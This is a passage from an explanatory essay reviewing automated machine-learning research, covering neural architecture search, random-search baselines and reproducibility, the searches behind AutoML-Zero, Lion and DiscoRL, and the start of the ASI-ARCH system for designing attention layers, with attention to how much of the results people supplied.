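4. The controller's weights change so that it makes the choices behind good networks more often.

The last step follows a rule from reinforcement learning:

change in the controller ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P(choices)

Here R is the reward, b is a running average of recent rewards, and the last factor is the direction that makes the same choices more probable. If b is 0.70, a reward of 0.75 makes the network's choices a little more probable, and a reward of 0.60 makes them less probable by twice as much. The controller gets a single number for dozens of choices and can't tell which ones helped, so it needs a great many examples.

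Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, each on its own GPU (the type of chip used for most AI training). The search took 28 days, according to a later paper from the same group, or about 22,400 GPU-days. The winning design had a test error of 3.65%, against 3.74% for a comparable hand-designed network and 3.46% for the best hand-designed one in their comparison.

The 3.65% error was only partly due to the controller. Its design had an error of 4.47%, which the researchers reduced by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also chosen where the network would shrink the image and required the controller to design layers in blocks of three.

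They ran a second search on Penn Treebank, a benchmark for predicting the next word in a text. The usual score is perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network repeats at every step. The cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier result. It also beat an LSTM at predicting single characters, and it slightly improved a Google translation system whose settings engineers had tuned for LSTMs.

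A year later, in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched for two small modules, called cells, rather than a whole network. Good hand-designed image networks tend to repeat the same module many times, so the team stacked copies of the cells in an arrangement designed by people. One cell keeps the image the same size and the other halves it. The search took four days on 500 GPUs, or 2,000 GPU-days.

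The search ran entirely on CIFAR-10. To move to ImageNet, the team stacked more copies of the cells and trained the new network from scratch. The resulting network, NASNet, classified 82.7% of the images correctly, 1.2 points better than the best published hand-designed network. It matched the best unpublished one with a little over half the computation. As part of a system for locating objects in photographs, NASNet scored 43.1% on a standard test, up from the previous best of 39.1%.

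### Evolution without a controller

The controller turned out to be optional. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the same space of cells with a method that fits in a few lines. They started with 100 random architectures, trained and scored each one, and then repeated this cycle:

1. Draw 25 architectures from the population at random.
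2. Copy the most accurate of the 25 and make one random change, such as rerouting a connection or swapping one operation for another.
3. Train and score the copy, and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest architecture, however good it is.

Unusually, the search removes the oldest architecture rather than the worst. Real and colleagues suspect that this helps because training is noisy. If the best architectures could stay forever, one that got lucky in training could keep its high score and produce offspring for the rest of the search, an example of the winner's curse. When every architecture is removed early, a design survives only through its descendants, each of which must also train well. The team tested this on an artificial search problem in which noise was the only difficulty, and removing the oldest worked better.

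Each full search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs for about a week, or 3,150 GPU-days. The best network, AmoebaNet-A, scored 82.8% on ImageNet at about NASNet's size, and 83.9% after the team enlarged it to more than five times as many weights. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search. In five repeats of each method, evolution reached good designs sooner than reinforcement learning, but the two finished at about the same accuracy.

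### From thousands of GPU-days to a few

All of these searches trained a network, took one number from it and discarded its weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) kept the weights. Its method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate as a part. Two candidates that use the same operation in the same place share that operation's weights.

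The search alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. It first trains the weights for one pass through the data, using architectures that the controller generates. It then freezes the weights and trains the controller, scoring each generated architecture with the shared weights on a small batch of validation images. At the end, the controller generates several architectures, and the one with the best score is trained from scratch. The whole process took under 16 hours on a single GPU.

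DARTS goes further and removes the controller. In Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), *DARTS*, every connection in a cell starts as a blend of all the possible operations:

output = Σ pᵢ · operationᵢ(input), where pᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σ exp(αⱼ)

The numbers α set the share of each operation in the blend, and the shares add up to 1. Because these numbers can vary smoothly, the search can adjust them by gradient descent, the same method that trains the weights. It alternates between adjusting α to reduce the error on validation images and adjusting the weights to reduce the error on training images. When the search finishes, each connection keeps only the operation with the largest share. For example, a connection with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keeps only the first operation. The search never ran the resulting network, which Liu and colleagues retrain from scratch.

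| Search | Strategy | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning on cells | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution on cells | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 5 | 2.76% |

(AmoebaNet-B is a variant that Real and colleagues evolved in a larger space. The GPUs differ from row to row, so the costs are only roughly comparable.)

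The errors aren't quite comparable either, because the networks in the last four rows were trained with CutOut, which blanks out a random square of each training image, and Zoph and Le's was not. CutOut alone lowered NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%, a larger change than the difference between the best and worst of those four networks.

### Taking the search strategy away

Researchers can test what a search strategy contributes by replacing it with random selection. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one architecture from the search space and uses it, from random search, which draws many, scores them all and keeps the best. Random search is therefore a much stronger baseline.

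The methods that needed the most computation had beaten random search in their own papers. NASNet's search, for example, found a network over one percentage point more accurate than random search did with the same number of tries. The methods that needed less computation had been compared with weaker baselines. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random pair of cells, which had an error of 6.77% after training, against 3.54% for ENAS without CutOut.

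Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with adequate compute. Their version draws architectures at random, trains each for one epoch, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. Because it drops poor designs early, it could try more than 700 architectures on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days.

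In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, the best architecture found by random search had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than the 2.89% published for ENAS. On Penn Treebank, random search got a perplexity of 56.4, compared with a published 56.3 for ENAS. Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce that figure, and the ENAS cell got only 58.6 when trained with the DARTS code. They concluded that random search did at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks.

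"Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search" (2019) reported that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on CIFAR-10 and on the Penn Treebank language benchmark. This slightly overstates the CIFAR-10 result. The 2.85% error for random search came from the best of ten training runs, which averaged 3.03%, and no average is available for ENAS's 2.89%. The ENAS search also took much less compute. DARTS beat this form of random search on both benchmarks. However, an earlier random search baseline on CIFAR-10, which tried only 24 architectures, had an average error of 3.29%, so a larger search budget removed about half of DARTS's apparent advantage.

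Li and Talwalkar also combined random search with shared weights. They trained the shared weights on random architectures, used them to score thousands more, and retrained the best. This method averaged 2.85% error on CIFAR-10 and reached a perplexity of 55.5 on text, where DARTS had 55.7. When they repeated the text search with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), the perplexity was 56.5, a larger change than the 0.2-point difference from DARTS.

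This would not have shown in most papers of the time, because most reported only one run. Li and Talwalkar looked at 12 papers that had presented new search methods at the main machine-learning conferences since 2018, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Rankings from short training runs could also be misleading. When Li and Talwalkar repeated DARTS, their four searches produced four architectures, and the one that ranked first after 100 epochs of training ranked last after 600.

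In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues used the weaker baseline, random sampling. They ran each search ten times with different seeds and compared the winners with ten randomly drawn architectures, all trained in the same way. On text, ENAS averaged a perplexity of 59.9, random architectures 60.1 and DARTS 60.6. On CIFAR-10, random architectures averaged about 96.5% accuracy and the best search method 96.9%.

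Yu and colleagues say that the methods do no better than chance, which fits the text results but is too strong for the image results. Their statistical tests show that two of the three main methods had a real advantage over random architectures on CIFAR-10, though it was very small, at less than half a point.

They also found that a likely cause was the poor ranking of architectures under shared weights. They used search spaces that were small enough to train every candidate separately, or that already had results available, and compared the true ranking with the ranking under shared weights. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.195 for image networks. Shared weights therefore put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. For recurrent networks, tau was zero. When the team trained the image candidates separately, the search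 beat random sampling by a clear margin.

Better shared weights may not be enough to make architecture search much better than random search. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that in several search spaces, the ranking of architectures under shared weights matched their ranking after separate training reasonably well, but weight sharing still rarely beat random search by much.

### Where the accuracy came from

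If most architectures in a search space are nearly as good as the winner, something else must be making them good. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each pair, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained them all with the same recipe. They then calculated

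relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

On CIFAR-10, where the developers had tuned their methods, seven of the eight search methods beat the average random architecture, by at most 0.74%. On the other four datasets, the networks found by search did worse than random ones in 12 of 32 cases. Only one method, PDARTS, beat random architectures on all five datasets. All five datasets consisted of photographs, with subjects such as flowers, sports and rooms.

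The training recipe mattered far more than the architecture. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to one with every trick in recent use. Accuracy rose by more than three points from the plainest recipe to the fullest. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

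The search space itself limited how much a search could gain. The team fully trained 214 random architectures from it, and their accuracies ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Swapping in a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the average accuracy by only 0.18 points. The number of stacked cells, which people choose, had a much larger effect.

Differences this small are hard to measure. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, the accuracy of each changed by 0.13 points on average, and the two rankings had a tau of only 0.48. If the noise follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 0.115 points. Quality then accounts for

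1 − (0.115² / 0.23²) ≈ 75%

of the variance in the scores. By the shrinkage formula, about three quarters of a winner's lead over the average should be real, counting only the noise from training. The best of the 214 architectures was 0.53 points above average, so around 0.4 points of that was probably genuine. The search strategies were therefore competing for a prize of less than half a point in a space that people had already filled with good networks.

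### Where search does beat chance

A fair defense of these methods is that random search does best in a narrow space. If one architecture in ten is excellent, ten random tries will probably find one. If only one in a million is, random search needs around a million training runs, while a strategy that learns from its results might need far fewer.

NASBench-101 is a table of results for all 423,624 architectures in a small search space, so researchers can simulate a search by looking up scores. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used it to test random search with 2,000 architectures per run. The selected architectures averaged 93.66% accuracy on the test images, while an ideal search that knew all the results would have reached 94.18%. With perfectly accurate scores, the best of 2,000 random draws would rank about 212th in the table on average, so accuracy could still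 improve by half a point over designs already in the top 0.1%.

That gap is real but modest, and most of the search spaces that matter are far larger. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) compared weight sharing with random search in increasingly difficult spaces, with networks that had to run at a set speed. Random search was given 15 to 30 fully trained networks, which took about as much compute as one run of weight sharing. Weight sharing did substantially better on some of the large, realistic problems. This fits earlier results, in which Zoph and colleagues found a smaller gap between reinforcement learning and random search in the space of cells than Zoph and Le had found in their more open space.

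Searched networks were also useful. The networks in Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le's "EfficientNet" (2019) became a common choice for practical image recognition. The largest reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as a giant AmoebaNet with some eight times as many parameters. However, a search designed only the smallest network. Tan and Le made the larger ones with a formula that increases depth, width and image size together. They found the formula's settings with a small separate search. EfficientNet shows that automated design can be part of an excellent product, but it's weak evidence of how much the automation contributed.

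### Unfamiliar tasks

People had spent years working out which components suit the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a task for which nobody has prepared the search space is a better test of generality.

*NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) collects ten tasks, among them classifying heart recordings, finding cosmic rays in telescope images and predicting distances within proteins. Several modern search methods did well on some tasks and extremely badly on others. *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), a smaller study, used DARTS to design networks that label the regions of overhead images. Cells with the same connections but randomly chosen operations did about as well as the cells DARTS found.

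White and colleagues point to better results on several little-studied datasets, where searched networks beat the best hand-designed ones. One method they describe keeps a standard hand-designed network and searches only for the size and spacing of its filters. This is a sensible way to adapt a good network to new data, but it depends even more on the human design than NASNet did.

Research on neural architecture search has continued, with more than a thousand papers appearing in the two years before the survey by White and colleagues. Doubts about baselines also remain. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still describes random search as a strong baseline that often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget.

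One industrial use of architecture search is to reduce the computation and memory that existing models need. NVIDIA's "Puzzle" (2024) starts from a trained language model, prepares less demanding substitutes for its layers, and searches for the combination that preserves the most quality within given speed and memory limits. NVIDIA released language models made this way in 2025. More ambitious searches now use language models to propose designs.

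### The designer stayed the same

The first of the four conditions, a real gain in score, holds reasonably well for these searches, and NASNet kept its high rank on Recht and colleagues' new photographs. But at least in the searches that used less compute, most of the accuracy came from the search space and the training recipe, both of which people designed.

The evidence on transfer is mixed. Cells found by a search on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet and in object detection, and the recurrent cell found for predicting words also worked for translation. The search methods were unreliable on less familiar tasks. In each case of transfer, only the layout carried over. The network had to learn the new task from scratch, and none of the searches produced a single network that could do many kinds of work.

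The experiments didn't test the third condition, that higher-scoring systems are better designers. NASNet can classify images but can't propose an architecture, so it couldn't become the next designer. In the evolutionary search, the designer was a rule for making random changes, and the rule stayed the same throughout. The controllers improved during a search by learning from the scores, but their own architecture never changed.

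Zoph and Le used an LSTM controller to design a recurrent cell that outperformed the LSTM at predicting text. They tried the cell in a translation system, but not in a controller. They could have run a swap test by building a second controller from the new cell, giving both controllers the same number of networks to train, and comparing the results. The controllers for NASNet and ENAS, in the next two years, were also LSTMs.

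Without a second designer there was no second round, so the fourth condition, that each round yields enough to sustain the next, also went untested. In Real and colleagues' comparison, accuracy levels off within a single search, and evolution and reinforcement learning approach about the same value. The largest improvement of the period was in the GPU time a search needed, which fell from 22,400 GPU-days to about five. Faster chips explain some of that drop, but most of it came from cells, shared weights and the blending of operations, all of which people invented. The searches couldn't have found those ideas, because their search spaces contained layers and connections but no search methods.

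## Automated search for learning algorithms: AutoML-Zero, Lion and DiscoRL

Architecture search changed a network's layout, but people chose how the network trained. Yang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the training recipe mattered far more than the layout. Between 2020 and 2025, three projects at Google searched for all or part of the learning procedure.

A learning procedure ought to transfer better than a network layout, because a layout for photographs may suit only photographs, while a good way of adjusting weights could help a network learn almost anything. The three projects selected their algorithms using very different numbers of tasks, so they offer some evidence on whether a broader suite produces more general results.

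### AutoML-Zero: learning from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searches over short computer programs built from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying, taking a sine or picking the larger of two numbers. The list leaves out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts, including layers, gradients and networks.

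Each program has three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn, which share a small memory. A computer scores the program like this:

1. It runs Setup once, to put starting values into the memory.
2. For each training example, it runs Predict, which makes a guess, and then Learn, which sees the right answer and may change anything in the memory.
3. For each validation example, it runs only Predict and records the error.
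4. It does the same on other tasks and takes the median result.

The search starts with a population of empty programs and evolves them using the same cycle that produced AmoebaNet. Each random change can add or delete an instruction, scramble one of the program's three parts, or alter what an instruction reads or writes. Because the tasks are tiny, each processor core can test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second.

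It needs that speed because good programs are extremely rare. In a random search on the easy problem of fitting a linear formula to data, only about one program in 10 million did better than the standard hand-designed method, even though the researchers had fixed each program's length and supplied only the operations needed. On other simple problems, the figure was as low as one in 10^12. At that frequency, a core testing 10,000 random programs a second would find a good one about every three years.

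Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easy problem, and its advantage grew as the problems got harder. On nonlinear data, random search found nothing. In the DARTS space, however, a randomly chosen architecture performed nearly as well as the one selected by the search.

### One task or a hundred

Real and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to breadth, using artificial tasks in which a "teacher", a two-layer network with random weights, supplied the right answers. When the search used a single task, the winning program contained the teacher's formula with the teacher's weights written in as constants, so it scored well without having to learn.

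When the search used 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, no fixed set of weights could do well on all of them. The winning program now contained working backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight in a network to reduce the error. In Chollet's terms, selecting on 100 tasks instead of one had produced a way of acquiring skill rather than just skill. The researchers made the discovery easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs, but they did that in both cases, so the difference came from the number of tasks.

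They then allowed all the operations and switched to real images. CIFAR-10's ten classes give 45 tasks of the form "tell class A from class B". The search used 36 of the pairs, and the researchers kept nine for choosing among the results. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on those nine. The best program then trained afresh on full-size images and on three other datasets:

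| Two-class tasks from | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.1% | 85.1% | 59.6% |
| Shrunken ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.9% |

The comparison was fair because the team used as much compute to tune the hand-designed models as to discover and tune the evolved one. The evolved program contained several techniques that people had already invented, including adding noise to the input and combining weights from different points in training.

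But a two-layer network was a weak baseline in 2020. Programs in the search space had no loops and processed one example at a time, so they couldn't express convolutions or batch normalisation, two standard parts of strong image networks. All four datasets also contain small images.

The programs also adapted to the length of training and the number of examples. When training lasted only 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that shrank as training went on. With 100 passes, only 3 of 30 did. With just 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a form of random noise inside the network, which guards against memorising the examples. With 800 examples, none of the 30 runs did. These adaptations are useful, but they mean that a search on short, small training runs will tend to find techniques suited to those conditions.

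Some of the fit to the search tasks was accidental. A program might use the product of two vectors as its learning rate because the product happened to be a good value on those tasks, and then fail on others. The researchers had to find such lines of code by hand and replace them with a constant they could tune.

### Lion: evolving an optimizer

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) aimed to find an algorithm that people would use in large-scale training. They kept neural networks and backpropagation and searched only for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

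Their search began with a population of copies of AdamW, the standard optimizer for most large networks. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way moves further than one whose gradients keep changing direction. The search needed a good starting point, because the best of more than two million random programs the team tested on a small task was still much worse than AdamW.

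Starting from AdamW, evolutionary search did better than both random search and tuning AdamW's constants, even though each of these used four times as much compute. The full search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

To limit compute, each candidate trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one chip. The optimizer's intended jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger. The team therefore tracked the search on a task about 500 times larger than the ones used for selection, and saw what it calls meta-overfitting, in which the score on the small tasks kept rising while the score on the larger task began to fall. The fall began 15% of the way through one run and 90% of the way through another. It began early in half of the 50 runs the team studied. In those runs the first condition could hold while the second failed, and a chart of the score on the small tasks would not have shown the failure.

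The remedy was to select in stages. Promising programs went on to a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there were tried on a task a hundred times larger. This removes many optimizers that work only on small tasks, but the larger tasks no longer count as held out because they are used for selection.

The surviving program was a mess. It took an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, among other steps that turned out not to matter, and the researchers simplified it by hand. What remained was Lion:

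c = 0.9·m + 0.1·g

new w = w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)

new m = 0.99·m + 0.01·g

Here w is a weight, g its current gradient, m a running average of past gradients and η the learning rate. The term λ·w is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Ignoring weight decay, if c is 0.003 for one weight and −2 for another, Lion lowers the first by η and raises the second by η.

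Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one average per weight instead of two. One image model that took at least 16 chips to train with AdamW took 8 with Lion.

Earlier optimizers had also used sign-based updates, but Lion introduced separate averaging rates, 0.9 for computing the step and 0.99 for the running average of past gradients. When Chen and colleagues used a single rate for both, Lion did worse than AdamW.

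The team reported that Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one type of image network by up to two percentage points, and that on a huge internal collection of photographs it reached the same accuracy with as little as a fifth of the computing. It also trained an image generator in 2.3 times fewer steps, and a language model on a collection of books twice as fast. Google deployed it in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. But in the team's largest language experiment, which used models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, Lion made no difference to perplexity. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on an average of 24 tests, though the team acknowledges that perplexity is arguably the more reliable measure.

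### Lion against well-tuned rivals

How well an optimizer works depends strongly on settings such as the learning rate, so a new optimizer can look better than an old one just because its inventors tuned it more carefully. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) points out that this can happen without bad faith, since inventors know their own method best.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took an AdamW recipe that many papers had copied from GPT-3 and changed only the learning rate. This made a small language model train about twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore train twice as fast as the copied recipe and still be no better than well-tuned AdamW.

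Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. So the team tuned each of 11 optimizers separately. It changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated this until nothing did. It compared the optimizers at several model sizes, with up to eight times the usual amount of training data for each size.

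Under these conditions Lion was about as good as AdamW. It was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size in tests on models of up to about half a billion parameters.

The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, were human designs that multiply gradients by whole matrices rather than adjusting each weight separately. Even these were only about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The search that produced Lion probably couldn't have found them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it lacked the functions needed for the more advanced methods on which these optimizers are based.

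*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a smaller benchmark, also found a tuned AdamW hard to beat. On one of its text tasks, training with Lion broke down in two of three runs after a planned change in the training data. The study used only one batch size per task, though, and Lion's performance depends a good deal on batch size. In the original experiments, AdamW did best with batches of 256 images and Lion with 4,096. At 32,000 images per batch, Lion led AdamW by 2.5 points. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that larger batches helped Lion.

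The later tests mostly concern language models, so they don't overturn the original image results, but Lion no longer looks like a faster general-purpose optimizer. It still matches AdamW while using less memory, a respectable result for a program that began as random edits.

Short training runs may explain some of the original promise. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that many methods beat AdamW early on, but that AdamW narrowed the gap with some of them as training continued. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, and treats the agreement as evidence that they work. But that search scored its candidates after only 500 training steps, and the search that found Lion also used short runs. Given AutoML-Zero's results with 10 and 100 passes, the agreement could partly reflect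 what the two searches' tasks had in common.

### DiscoRL: a learning rule learned from games

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and a learning rule changes its weights so that it earns more reward. Most human-designed rules also train the agent to predict its future reward, which indicates whether a position is promising long before the agent scores.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaced the human-designed rule with a neural network. The network takes as input the rewards, whether the game has ended, how likely the agent was to choose the action it took, and 30 numbers that the agent produces alongside its actions. From these it calculates how the agent should change. Because the network isn't given the screen or the controls, the same rule can train agents for games in which these are quite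 different.

The 30 numbers had no preset meaning. After the network had learned from three families of toy problems, mostly small grids with objects to collect, the numbers turned out to encode predictions of future reward, so the search had rediscovered the central idea of the human-designed rules. The learned rule could then train agents to play a number of Atari games at a reasonable level, although its own training had involved nothing as complex.

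DiscoRL is a much larger version of this, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* and summarise in *disco rl*. It works as follows:

1. The rule's network starts with random weights, so at first it changes the agents at random.
2. A large population of agents plays, each in its own environment, and all of them learn by the same rule.
3. After some updates, the search measures how well the agents are doing.
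4. It works backwards through those updates to calculate how each weight in the rule should change for the agents to earn more, and averages the answer over the population.
5. It adjusts the rule and repeats, and fresh agents replace old ones along the way.

If θ stands for an agent's weights and η for the rule's, steps 2 to 4 amount to

new θ = θ + change(experience, η)

change in η ∝ average over agents of ∂(reward earned with new θ) / ∂η

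The derivative in the second line gives the direction in which to change every weight in the rule. Evolution uses only a score for each candidate, so it has to find a useful direction by trying many changes. Computing the derivative requires tracing each agent's learning backwards, which takes a great deal of memory and computation.

When the search is over, the researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents from scratch.

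### Whether more environments help

The DiscoRL team found its first rule, Disco57, by searching on the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. The team then tested it on two collections that the search had not used: ProcGen, which has randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional worlds. Adding both collections to the search produced a second rule, Disco103. The team tested both rules on three environments that neither search had used: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

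Oh and colleagues report that their rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, including some with very different screens and controls from the games in the search. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those in the search. Performance improved as the researchers used more environments, and more varied and complex ones.

That is stronger evidence for a broad suite than anything from architecture search, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The amount of experience the search used also mattered, and Disco103's extra environments were harder as well as different. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) proposes the missing comparison, in which two searches run for the same number of steps, but one replays a fixed set of games while the other gets new games throughout.

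Gaspard's experiment was a small version of DiscoRL that used random neural networks instead of human-made games. Some networks determined how a game's state changed after an action, and others determined the reward. The search used 16 of these games. On four other games from the same generator, the learning rule it found closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a human-designed learning algorithm from 2015.

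The rule did much worse on six human-designed tasks. It closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule's score and DQN's, depending on the task. (The untrained rule was no better than random play on the generated games, so the two measures are roughly comparable.) Testing only on new games from the same generator would have made the rule look almost as good as DQN in general. Gaspard can't tell whether the shortfall comes from too little variety or too little training, since the search used about 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57.

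Gaspard also tried the released Disco103 rule on the same six tasks, with small agents and far less training than in the DiscoRL experiments. DQN had the higher average on four tasks and Disco103 on two. Both of Disco103's wins were on Atari games that had been part of its search, although the agents now read the console's memory instead of the screen. DQN won both tasks that were entirely new to Disco103, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed arm. Gaspard used five agents per task and did not tune Disco103 separately for small networks, so this is weak evidence against the rule. But it does suggest that transfer to a new game is different from transfer to a new scale of training, as it was for Lion.

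All 103 environments also have only one learning agent, and adding more games like them wouldn't change that. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the question of what happens when such a rule trains an agent whose teammate is also learning, so that the environment keeps changing in response.

### What people supplied

| | AutoML-Zero | Lion | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
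| What the search could change | The whole learning program | The optimizer | The reinforcement-learning rule |
| Tasks used for selection | Tiny two-class image tasks | Small training jobs, then larger ones | 57, later 103, game environments |
| Transfer | Other small-image datasets | Large models of several kinds, with smaller gains after equal tuning | Unfamiliar games and larger agents |
| Supplied by people | Operations, tasks, repairs to the winning program | AdamW, functions, the series of larger tasks, simplification | Environments with rewards, the agents' design, the method for improving the rule |

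AutoML-Zero had the most open search space of the three projects and produced the least useful result. It could have found something unlike a neural network, but most of its effort went into rediscovering decades-old ideas. Lion and DiscoRL started much closer to working methods and produced more useful results. A designer that begins with the research literature, as the LessWrong plan proposed, would have a similar head start, but would probably also miss what researchers have missed.

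Varied tasks helped whenever they made a shortcut stop working. A hundred teachers made it useless to memorise one teacher's weights, and larger training jobs exposed optimizers that suited only small ones. Adding more small jobs would not have exposed those optimizers. The number of tasks in a suite therefore matters less than whether they differ in the ways the search could exploit, and people had to work out what those ways were.

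As in architecture search, the designer stayed the same. Lion couldn't have improved the search that found it, because that search made random changes and had no weights for an optimizer to adjust. The reinforcement-learning work came closer to improving its own designer. On most of its toy problems, the rule from 2020 outperformed a human-designed rule of the same general type as the one that had trained it. Researchers could run a swap test by letting a discovered rule direct the next search in place of the human-designed method. The test would be demanding, because improving a learning rule is very different from collecting objects on a grid, and a rule selected on games would not have been selected for that.

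## ASI-ARCH: language models that design attention layers

Early architecture searches chose from a fixed set of layers, and the searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion made random edits to programs. A language model can instead read about a type of network, propose a change and write the code for it. This is much closer to the designer the LessWrong plan needs, because the model starts from what researchers already know and can write operations outside any predefined set.

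Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) used language models this way in a system called ASI-ARCH, which designs attention layers, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The title of their paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, refers to the Go program whose 37th move in one game surprised experts. The first version presented ASI-ARCH as superintelligence for AI research. The 2026 revision makes smaller claims and adds some useful tests.

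### Attention with a fixed-size memory

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, attention lets each token use information from the tokens before it. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. This takes about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for one of 10,000.

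Linear attention replaces those comparisons with a fixed-size memory, a matrix W. Each token writes its value into W under its key, and a later token with query q reads out W·q. The work per token stays the same however long the text is. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, timed training steps on texts of 32,000 tokens. A step took 3.37 seconds with standard attention and 0.96 seconds with Gated DeltaNet, a linear design.

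The drawback is that a small memory fills up, and values stored under similar keys get mixed together. DeltaNet, the design that ASI-ARCH started from, reduces this by writing only a correction:

new W = W + β·(v − W·k)·kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, W·k is what the memory already returns for that key, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strong the correction is. Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key and the new value is 5. Simple linear attention adds 5, so the memory returns 8 next time. DeltaNet with β = 1 adds only the difference, 2, so the memory returns 5. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the old memory a little at each step, so that older information fades.

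### Researcher, engineer and analyzer

ASI-ARCH's task was to rewrite the DeltaNet layer so that models using it predict text and answer questions better, without going back to the cost of standard attention. Language models, mainly OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, played every role. One round goes like this:

1. The researcher receives a parent design, drawn at random from the ten best so far, and four more from places 11 to 50 as examples. It also gets summaries of earlier experiments. It writes a short rationale for a change, and then the code.
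2. Other model calls check that the idea isn't a near-copy of an old one, that the cost doesn't grow too fast with the length of the text, and that the layer can't see future tokens. If the design fails, it goes back for a rewrite.
3. The engineer trains a small model with the new layer and repairs the code if it crashes. It stops any run that is far slower than its peers.
4. The analyzer writes a report on the result, with the help of notes from published papers, and stores it for later rounds.

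The 50 best designs formed the pool of parents. The pool did not change for the first 200 trials, and then the system updated it every 50 results.

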